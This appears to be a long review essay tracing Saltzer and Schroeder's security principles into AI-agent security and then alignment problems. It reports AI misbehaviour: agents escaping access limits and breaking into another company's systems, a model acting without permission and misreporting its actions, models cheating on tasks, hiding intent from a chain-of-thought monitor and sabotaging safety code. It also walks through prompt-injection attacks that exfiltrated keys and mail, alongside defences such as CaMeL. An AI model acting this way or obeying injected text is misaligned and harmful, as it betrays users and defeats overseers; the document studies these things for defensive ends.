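An AI agent has no fixed code for an outsider to inspect, since it works out its steps after someone tells it what to do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that controls a browser. Its user asks it to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, saying that the job is done. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read the discussion but no longer needs to write anything.

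The safest way to change the permissions is to erase the agent's record of the conversation and start again, but the agent then loses everything useful it has learned. If it keeps the record, text that strangers wrote in the issue may influence which permissions it gets next. The job can also grow for good reasons. For example, if issue 745 depends on another issue, a helpful summary covers both, even though the user mentioned only one.

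A correct list of permissions must still be enforced at the right level. A browser agent acts by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. The ceLLMate system therefore applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website, where the two actions look different.

Other agent designers have borrowed app permissions from phones. Many agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires each skill to declare its permissions, as an Android app does, and cites the 1975 principles as its starting point. Software outside the model then checks each action against the declared permissions and may refuse it or ask the user. In tests, SkillGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 36.7 to 18.0 per cent when the malicious instructions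 were obvious, and from 35.3 to 20.7 per cent when they blended in with the rest of the skill. The researchers concluded that some permissions needed to be narrower.

Despite these difficulties, official guidance now recommends least privilege for agents. In July 2026 an international group of researchers, companies and government bodies that had met in Singapore published ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Least privilege comes first, but the principles are ordered by the stages of building and running an agent, not by importance. The group called least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, citing guidance from Singapore, the United States and China. It also asked for permissions that change with the task, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

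### The agent as a confused deputy

Agents are also easier to trick than ordinary programs. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish two kinds of prompt injection. In direct injection, an attacker adds malicious instructions to the user's input. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in a web page or document that the agent later reads. In both cases, the model receives trusted and untrusted text in a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart.

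An agent that obeys such text is a confused deputy, as the browsing agents were. Someone who emails Jones cannot read the rest of his mailbox, but Jones's agent can, and it may follow instructions in the email to forward what it finds.

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, which makes it harder to know whose authority they are using. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes giving an agent only the permissions shared by every person and agent in the chain that delegated the task. Suppose Jones may read the stock levels and the payroll, and his planning agent may read the stock levels and send email. A second agent working for the planner could then at most read the stock levels.

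This rule stops authority from growing as agents pass work along. But the sender of a malicious email is not in the chain, so the agent keeps every permission that Jones and his agents share, and the attacker can exploit those. Tallam measured only the part of the design that makes the decisions, not a complete system with a working agent.

### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other companies, analyses eleven real attacks on agents. The researchers marked which of five security principles each attack had violated:

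| Principle | Attacks marked |
|---|---|
| Sensitive information must not flow to untrusted places | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Attackers must not be able to alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
| The design must allow for human mistakes | 2 |

They also find a breach of least privilege in a seventh attack, in which a malicious document planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory feature and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. The app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it.

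In one of the six attacks in the table, hidden instructions in a file made Anthropic's Claude Code leak secret keys from a developer's machine. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it mistakenly let one harmless-looking network command run without approval. Another attack targeted Devin, a programming agent with a website-testing tool that could make any port on its machine public. The attacker used the tool to open Devin's entire file system to the internet.

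These counts do not measure how common each weakness is, because ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger. As with Saltzer's cases, it matters more whether the designers could realistically have followed the principles. Anthropic could easily have required approval for one more command. Microsoft's Copilot is a harder case. A malicious message made it search the user's other mail and hide what it found in a link. Summarising one message requires access only to that message, but people also want Copilot to search their mail, and there is no way to know which task they want until they ask.

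Least privilege also does not restrict what an agent does with information it legitimately has. An agent that books a trip may need both a passport number and access to the web, but the number should go only to the airline. This is why the researchers marked information flow in all eleven attacks.

### Planning before reading

In March 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that controls both the agent's actions and the flow of its data. It develops an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, only one of which can act. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

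1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email but does not show it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the email. Before sending anything, it checks this record against a policy. If the policy permits only recipients the user trusts, the interpreter sends the reminder to a known address and asks the user about an unknown one.

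Malicious text in the email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's proposal had no defence against this, so Debenedetti and colleagues added the fourth step. The text cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. CaMeL therefore gives the agent a known job, and least privilege can again be defined for it, as it can for an app. CaMeL's designers call the records attached to data "capabilities". These records describe where the data came from and who may read it, but unlike a KeyKOS capability, they do not themselves grant access.

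CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents with the policies switched off. A coordinating agent copied text from a database into a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so instructions planted in the database made it email job applicants' details to an outsider, although each agent had kept to its own plan. The researchers, who included one of CaMeL's designers, fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separately protected agents and never with the new method.

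### What the protection costs

CaMeL agents complete fewer tasks, but estimates of the loss vary widely. The three estimates below all use AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with matching attacks.

| Test | Completed with CaMeL | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' own, 2025 | 77% | 84% for an undefended agent |
| Rerun on 16 banking tasks, 2026 | 37.5% | 67 to 71% for CaMeL without its policy checks |
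| Adapted run on 97 tasks, 2026 | 30% | 61% for a rival defence |

The banking results are from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), and the last row is from *SecureClaw* (2026). Both papers present designs that compete with CaMeL, and the 97-task run used a modified version of it, so CaMeL's designers might have got better results. The banking figures are also imprecise because the test had so few tasks. The security results agree, however. None of the 629 attacks in the 97-task run succeeded, and neither did any attack that ran to completion in the banking test with the policies on.

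The banking test also separates the effects of the plan and the policies. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed attack runs. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. They might be more useful against an attacker who knew about CaMeL and concentrated on altering data.

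Some tasks require what a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill whose details are in an untrusted file. Garby and colleagues let their agent approve particular uses of untrusted data while planning, before it has read any. It completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attack runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

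### The case for more robust models

Those two failures support the other main approach, training models to recognise and resist manipulation. A record of where data came from cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file, but a model that processes the text might detect something odd. With a robust model, users also don't have to write a policy, and the model can still change its plan in response to new information.

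Training has brought real progress. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model succeeded about 1 per cent of the time in its own browser tests, though the company said this was still a meaningful risk. Willison considers 99 per cent a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the 1 per cent that works. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Published defences have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In October 2025 researchers from several AI companies and universities broke 12 such defences, most with attack success rates above 90 per cent.

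The two approaches are compatible. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss in completed tasks from outside controls tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones.

More capable models may also be harder to confine. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped the limits on their access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such failures call for better confinement and do not prove that confinement is hopeless. That argument is hard to refute, since one can blame almost any escape on a mistake in the confinement. The paper's stronger argument is that, if the checks work correctly, removing a permission never allows an action that the policy used to forbid, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack may leave it more vulnerable to another.

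## Why the principles outlasted their mechanisms, and which did not hold

In 2012 Richard Smith, a security consultant who had just written a beginners' textbook, compared his own list of basic principles with Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list. He concluded that five of their eight principles still thrived: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. He thought the security community had ignored or abandoned the other three: economy of mechanism, complete mediation and psychological acceptability.

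Smith chose the principles in his textbook for teaching. Each needed a memorable name, had to describe what practitioners already did, and had to come up repeatedly during the course. A rule that only a few good designers follow would fail the second condition, so his verdict is about common practice in 2012, not whether the three principles were good advice.

### The three principles Smith gave up

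Smith argued against economy of mechanism on the grounds that nobody pays for simplicity. Software companies make money by selling new versions, and every new feature makes the system more complicated. He was right about whole systems. The source code of Linux, for example, has more than doubled since 2015. But companies have also put small trusted parts beside the large ones, such as the secure processor in a phone or Amazon's Firecracker. Neumann thought that designers of critical systems should aim to manage complexity because they often cannot remove it. Making part of a system tolerate faults, for example, often roughly doubles the size of that part.

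Smith called complete mediation "sensible but obsolete", using the example of a company that wants to block malicious email. A firewall examines only separate packets, a mail server scans the whole message, and the user's computer may check its signature, so no single device has enough information to decide. In a later article, *Teaching with Design Principles*, he still considered the principle impractical in layered networks.

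This argument works only against a single central checker, which the 1975 principle does not require. Google's Zanzibar and Chrome's browser process check access in systems with many parts. Virus scanning also differs from mediation. A scanner estimates whether a message is harmful, while mediation checks whether someone has permission, and Jones may be entitled to receive the message that infects his computer. The principle has held up less well where systems reuse earlier access decisions, since many cloud services still accept a token after an administrator has revoked it.

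Smith called psychological acceptability an excellent goal that people mostly ignored. Users were resigned to passwords, and the usual tools for editing file permissions were so crude that only an expert could predict what a change would do. That assessment was fair in 2012, but practice has since improved with WhatsApp's automatic encryption, passkeys and Android's photo picker, although the approval prompts of AI agents repeat some old mistakes.

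One of Smith's favourable verdicts, on least common mechanism, has aged badly too, because cloud companies have put strangers back on the same processor.

Neumann wrote in 2017 that all eight principles were still relevant. He had helped write the first Multics manual and was working on CHERI, so he was not a neutral judge. But he also warned that the principles can conflict. A single login for many services is easy to use, but an attacker who steals it gets into all of them. The Unix superuser mechanism is simple but violates least privilege.

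### How the list was rewritten

Saltzer revised the list in the 2009 textbook he wrote with Frans Kaashoek. They kept economy of mechanism, fail-safe defaults, complete mediation, least privilege and least common mechanism as security principles, and made open design a principle for systems in general. They restated psychological acceptability as "least astonishment". Smith preferred this version because it is stated as a problem to avoid rather than a benefit that is hard to describe. It is also a weaker requirement, since passwords, as Smith noted, no longer astonished anyone but were still a nuisance.

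The textbook added "minimize secrets", because secrets tend to leak and a few are easier to replace than many. Smith knew of a fighter aircraft project that needed dozens of separately managed keys, which he called a management nightmare. The textbook also added "design for iteration", which means that designers should expect their own errors, state their assumptions openly, and revise them when someone finds a hole.

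Complete mediation now required a system to check who sent a request, whether anyone had altered it on the way, and whether the sender had permission. Checking for alteration matters much more on a network than inside one time-sharing machine. The case for fail-safe defaults now included the argument that most users never change their settings.

The textbook's security principles do not include separation of privilege, one of the five principles Smith describes as thriving. The nearest replacement is defence in depth, which adds redundant layers, such as a firewall in front of a service that already encrypts its traffic. But one administrator may control every layer, so defence in depth does not guarantee that two people must agree.

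Official lists of security principles have become longer. The 2022 edition of NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* has about 30, including least privilege under its original name and several other 1975 principles under new names, such as "mediated access", "least sharing" and "reduced complexity".

In *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030*, Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2024) asked whether the principles suit code written by AI. They had ChatGPT write password-storage code five times and scored the results against a published checklist. The average was 3 out of 8, rising to 5 when they included the checklist in the request. The scores are rough, because the points on the checklist add up to only 7. Newer models also write much better code.

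The researchers also had ChatGPT assess its code against the 1975 principles and found that it misapplied many of them. But they made a similar mistake when they cited ChatGPT's easy interface as an example of economy of mechanism rather than psychological acceptability. They concluded that the principles need reworking for newer threats, such as attackers who tamper with a model's training data.

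### The two doubted rules

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that work factor and compromise recording suited computers, but both are now standard practice.

Engineers use work factor whenever they choose the length of an encryption key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to test them all. Teachers also use a broader version of the rule. Wagner (2021) begins *Security Principles*, his Berkeley course notes, by telling students not to buy a $10,000 firewall to protect $1,000 worth of trade secrets.

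Engineers still cannot calculate the work factor of most other attacks. Smith added that it is hard to compare the effort of guessing a key with that of scanning a network for a vulnerable server. Work factor therefore became standard mainly where Saltzer and Schroeder had said it could be calculated.

Saltzer and Schroeder were more clearly wrong about the future of compromise recording. Networks have since made the records harder for an intruder to alter, because a computer can immediately send them to a machine the intruder does not control. Saltzer and Kaashoek wanted a tamper-proof log of every decision to grant or refuse access, which investigators could use to trace an intruder and designers could use to find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

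In *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of his article, Smith suggested another reason for the change. Engineers in 1975 expected a system they had secured to stay secure if people operated it correctly. Modern systems change constantly, so someone has to keep watching them. In 2016 he added "Trust, but verify" to his textbook's list.

Some organisations rely on detection instead of prevention. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of casinos, which may not look for fraud unless the day's takings differ significantly from what they expect.

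### Competing explanations

The principles may have lasted because every shared platform brings together people who distrust one another and programs that contain mistakes. If so, we would expect designers to neglect the principles when nobody shares and return to them when sharing resumes. The history largely fits. Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that early personal computers had one user and no network, so manufacturers saved money by leaving protection out. The early internet served mostly cooperating academics. Encryption software would have slowed it too much, and encryption hardware was expensive and subject to export controls. After the internet opened to business in 1994, designers had to add protection quickly.

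If people keep needing the principles, those who have not read the 1975 paper should end up reinventing them. According to the lecture slides, many ideas known in 1975 "keep getting independently 're-discovered'". Chrome's designers did not cite the paper and may be an example, but they had probably absorbed its ideas from later systems.

The principles also help because testing cannot confirm that a system is secure, which would be true even if its users trusted one another. Least privilege leaves an attacker fewer ways in, and economy of mechanism makes it easier for designers to find the ways in that remain.

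The seL4 kernel suggests that economy of mechanism still matters where proof can replace testing, because its developers could complete their proof only for a small kernel. If untestability were the main reason for the principles, they should matter less in such systems. An isolated machine that runs only its manufacturer's code would help separate untestability from sharing among distrustful users as explanations, because it has no such users but still cannot be tested completely. Safety engineers often keep such code small and divided because they fear accidents, so sharing is probably not the whole explanation.

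Neither explanation accounts for why the mechanisms were replaced. The mechanisms depended on prices and hardware, as the fate of Multics showed. The lecture slides describe the 1975 paper's section on protection hardware as "more or less outdated", though CHERI has since revived some of its ideas.

A less flattering explanation is that the principles are so loosely worded that people can make them fit anything. Patnaik and colleagues' reading of economy of mechanism supports this. But some new readings are faithful. *Follow Good Principles*, part of a Linux programming guide, interprets least common mechanism as advice to limit the use of `/tmp`, a directory where many programs keep temporary files. A shared temporary file caused the CTSS password leak. Researchers could test how loose the wording is by asking several reviewers, before anyone has attacked a new design, which principles it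 breaches. If the reviewers disagreed widely, or flaws later appeared in places they had not flagged, the principles would be of little use as warnings.

Most of the principles appeared in the Orange Book. Teaching may also have preserved them, though Smith's evidence is mixed. He reviewed 12 textbooks from the previous ten years and found that almost all taught least privilege, but only a few discussed the 1975 list. A 2010 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog repeated a description of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper as one of the "most cited, least read" works in the field. The post's writer admitted never having read the paper, then illustrated the eight principles with scenes from Star Wars.

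Official support did not save other lists of security principles. In 1991 the US National Research Council recommended drafting a standard set. An international organisation published "Generally Accepted System Security Principles" between 1996 and 1999, then apparently ran out of money. Another group's attempt to revive the project in 2003 also failed. Teaching has probably preserved the names of the 1975 principles more than the practice. Teaching and loose wording best explain why people still recommend principles they do not follow. Sharing and the limits of testing better explain why designers return to those principles after a failure.

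### Can anyone prove a principle wrong?

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016) makes the charge of vagueness more precise. He argues that nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require a secure system without the measure, but a system that nobody has broken into may still be insecure. New attacks can therefore justify adding measures, but no observation can justify dropping one. He makes the same objection to claims that a measure improves security. His argument works against the claim that every system without least privilege is insecure. But Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious, and researchers can compare failures over a fixed period. The PCT flaw, for example, allowed a comparison between two versions of Windows with different defaults. People also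 drop measures in practice, as NIST did with regular password changes.

### Scoring the eight

Encryption gave open design its clearest test. The US government developed its current encryption standard, AES, through an open process and published the test results. According to Smith, even the National Security Agency, which had resisted open designs for decades, now uses AES for classified information. The committee that designed WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi, charged its members a substantial fee. Saltzer and Kaashoek report that the fee apparently discouraged security researchers from taking part, and that researchers found several problems as soon as they examined the finished standard. Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will review it. According to the lecture slides, the source code of Firewall-1, a commercial firewall, was open for years before anyone looked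 at it.

The table applies the three tests of whether a principle has lasted. The last column counts only failures that designers could realistically have prevented by following the principle.

| Principle | Still recommended | Routinely built into products | Failures traceable to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes, almost everywhere | Yes on phones and in browsers, often not in clouds or AI agents | Yes: Capital One |
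| Fail-safe defaults | Yes | Increasingly, since about 2003 | Yes: Blaster, the PCT flaw |
| Complete mediation | Yes, though Smith disagrees | Yes within one machine, partly across services | Yes: the file-deletion flaw |
| Open design | Yes | Yes in encryption, mixed elsewhere | Yes: WEP |
| Separation of privilege | Yes, though missing from the 2009 security list | Commonly offered for logins, less often for software releases | Yes: the doctored system tape |
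| Least common mechanism | Yes, often under another name | Partly, because clouds save money by sharing | Yes: the CTSS password leak |
| Economy of mechanism | Yes | Only in small trusted parts | No clear case |
| Psychological acceptability | Yes | Increasingly, since about 2016 | Yes: the CTSS password printout, and PGP in tests |

Economy of mechanism has the weakest record. A simple length check would have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, and nobody could realistically have rebuilt Linux around a microkernel in time to stop its known flaws. The last column shows that breaking a principle has caused failures, but not how often it does, because most of these cases became known for being instructive.

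### The maxims that people dropped

The eight principles may look wise partly because people have forgotten other advice. Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883, and most experts now remember only the one about secrecy. In 1969 Neumann listed 17 qualities of a good system, from "automatedness" to "uniformity". Several, such as portability, are now ordinary goals of software engineering, but his list never became as well known as Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list.

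Some advice in the 1975 paper has since gone out of favour, such as its suggestion that passwords might have an expiry date to limit how long a stolen one would be useful. Some principles in later lists did not hold either. NIST's 33 principles of 2004 included isolating systems open to the public from those critical to the organisation's mission, but Smith pointed out that a company relying on internet sales has to ignore this rule.

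Of these sources, Smith's textbook review comes closest to counting what survived, but Smith started with a famous list and looked at how much of it remained. A fair count would track every protection rule published in the 1970s, and Smith cites no such count.

Without one, luck is hard to rule out. If half of all maxims disappeared each decade regardless of merit, 1 in 32 would remain after five decades, and a field that started with 256 would still have eight. But Saltzer and Schroeder chose their eight as a set in 1975, before anyone knew which would last. If each had an independent 1 in 32 chance of surviving, the chance of all eight surviving would be 1 in 32⁸, or about one in a trillion.

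That figure greatly overstates the case against luck, because all eight principles appeared in one famous paper, so their chances of lasting were linked. Luck may have made the paper famous. But its password advice and its section on protection hardware did not last as well as the principles, so fame cannot be the only reason the principles lasted.

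## Alignment principles from reinforcement-learning agents to language models

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Its best-known early list sets out problems, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's gave rules for builders. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a trained system could cause accidents, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list to explain accidents, although AI systems had changed greatly by then.

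In 2016, alignment researchers mostly pictured a reinforcement-learning agent that starts with almost no knowledge and tries actions in a game or simulation. The agent receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Since about 2020 the main systems have been language models, which first learn to predict text that people have written and so pick up a great deal about what people want. Developers then use rewards to train these models further, when they can already read instructions. The rewards were at first based on people's ratings of the models' answers, and more recently have also come from programming and mathematics tasks that software can mark.

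The five problems are regularities rather than design principles. They describe what tends to go wrong, as does "a measure that people optimise hard stops being a good measure", but not what a builder should do about it. Most of the methods proposed for solving them were mechanisms for one kind of agent, so the methods could disappear while the problems stayed.

### Side effects

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across an office will knock over a vase if that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the office contains too many other things to list.

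Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures how far the environment is from its original state, but a robot trained this way would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the environment with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings. The usual measure of influence counts a button that cuts off power to a million houses as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

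Researchers tested such ideas in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), two standard learning algorithms scored well on the visible reward but failed the tasks in which that reward left out something the designers cared about. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still described inverse reward design as promising. In this approach, an agent treats its reward as incomplete evidence of what the designer wanted.

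Researchers working on the leading systems have since largely dropped impact penalties and reward inference in gridworlds. These methods work best with a formal description of every state of the world, and nobody has one for an email account or a company's network. A language model can also infer, without a special penalty, that people dislike broken vases.

Language models still cause side effects. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a robot that breaks a vase because its designer forgot to mention it. OpenAI, by contrast, was testing for the unwanted behaviour, but its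 training had not made the model respect the limits.

### Safe exploration

A learning agent has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, but a cleaning robot should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues thought this was probably the most studied of the five problems. Existing proposals included learning from human demonstrations, practising in simulation, and letting the agent explore only where people could undo even its worst action. A small drone, for example, can experiment safely high above the ground.

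Preventing harm during training seemed easy with language models, because a bad sentence harms nobody at that stage. The problem returned when developers trained models to use computers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments. In September one of its agents used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

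By November, OpenAI held in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also had teams of its strongest models try to escape so that it could find remaining gaps. This applies the 2016 idea of bounded exploration, with sandboxes and virtual machines as the boundary.

### Scalable oversight

A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that somebody has dropped. Checking every decision would take its owner too long, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether the floor looks clean. These can miss what the owner would notice on a careful inspection.

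The 2016 paper proposed letting an agent see its true reward in only a small share of attempts, perhaps 10 per cent. A separate model could learn from these to predict the reward for the rest. In 2017 Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues showed that such a reward model could learn from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT. The reward model was probably the paper's most successful proposal. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent delegates to sub-agents and rewards them, also looked particularly promising in 2016 but never became nearly as important for training language models.

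Language models now do much of the grading, reading a record of each attempt and scoring it. But a grader can be misled about what happened. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and an overseer who relied on its account would have scored it too high.

### The boat that did not finish the race

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in ways the designers did not want. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If designers instead reward it for using more bleach, because keeping an office clean normally takes more, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

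OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress. They had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. Its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

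DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, which an agent receives for steps towards a goal. Shaping rewards can be safe if they depend only on the change in a measure of progress. The designer gives each state *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards the agent with Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that returns to its starting point receives a total shaping reward of zero, whatever it did on the way. If the boat instead receives 10 points for each target, every lap of the lagoon's three targets adds 30 points.

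This rule provably removes one kind of reward hacking, but to use it the designer needs a reliable measure of progress, and nobody has one for writing a good essay.

Clark and Amodei suggested human demonstrations, human feedback, and training on many games so that the agent would learn a "common sense" reward. Language model training has used something like all three. Clark and Amodei also warned that a learned reward might be unnaturally high for behaviour nobody wanted.

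### How over-optimisation grows

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this danger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect for every answer, so they treated a large reward model's score as the true reward. They trained other reward models to imitate that model, then optimised answers against the imitations.

In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score from the imitation. As *n* grows, the chosen answers become less typical of the language model. The KL divergence measures this change and is approximately ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in true reward follows

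*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

Here *a* reflects how much selection helps at first, and *b* how quickly the imitation's errors undo the benefit. The true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level of zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, these points are *d* = 5 and *d* = 10. The table also includes a less accurate imitation, with *b* = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | *d* | True reward, *b* = 0.1 | True reward, *b* = 0.25 |
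|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 | −15 |

With *b* = 0.1, nobody could sample enough answers to reach the peak. With *b* = 0.25, sampling 148 answers gives the best result, and a developer who sampled 22,000 would use far more compute to get a worse one. The imitation's own score would keep rising, so the developer couldn't use it to detect the decline.

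Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself and can move it much further from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward then followed a similar curve, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), where *d* measures how far the model has moved. With larger reward models, the true reward began to fall later.

The law suggests that developers should stop optimising early, but to know when to stop they need to measure the true reward, which they cannot do in practice. The study could measure it only because another model supplied it, so its figures may not carry over to human judgement.

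### Cheating by models that understand the task

Unlike a boat-racing agent, which has no idea what a race is, a language model can cheat even when it understands what the user wants. BGR's *Frontier AI like o3-mini can cheat to achieve goals* describes a study that OpenAI published in March 2025. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On difficult programming tasks, they sometimes wrote "Let's hack" and looked for a loophole. A less capable model, GPT-4o, could detect this by reading the chain of thought. But when OpenAI trained models to avoid being caught by this monitor, the models kept cheating and learned to hide their intention.

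In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and all ten answers were no.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In June 2026 METR reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 45, cheating in 15 and failing in 40. Its success rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success, and 53 per cent (45 of 85) if the testers exclude the attempts that involved cheating. The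 model's time horizon is therefore below four hours under the first method and above four hours under the other two.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible remedies for reward hacking, of which careful engineering has lasted best. Developers can repair the tests that models exploit, although, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged, nobody can expect to find every fault. Combining several rewards is still reasonable, but one exploit may defeat them all, much as one altered web page deceived all of Bybit's signers. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to be less prone to cheating and deception, but admitted in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the measures were imperfect.

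### New situations and wrong goals

Distributional shift occurs when the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which it was trained. A robot that learned to clean factories may damage an office with harsh chemicals or try to wash pets with soap. The danger is greatest when a system performs badly but remains confident.

One remedy in 2016 was to give more weight to training examples that resembled the new conditions. If noisy recordings make up 1 per cent of a speech system's training data but 50 per cent of its input in use, each noisy recording should count 50 times. This weighting does not help with situations missing from the training data. Language-model developers mostly relied on much broader data instead, so that few subjects would be completely new to the model.

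Models can still face new conditions in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited use.

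Models may also detect that they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests for deception, trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming, meaning pretending to be aligned while pursuing another aim. The share of tests in which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might come from models detecting the tests, and so might not carry over to ordinary use.

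A system can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which the player crosses a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but in the training levels an agent could earn it by pursuing either "get the coin" or "go right". Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

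Language models generalise from training less predictably. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12 per cent of tests.

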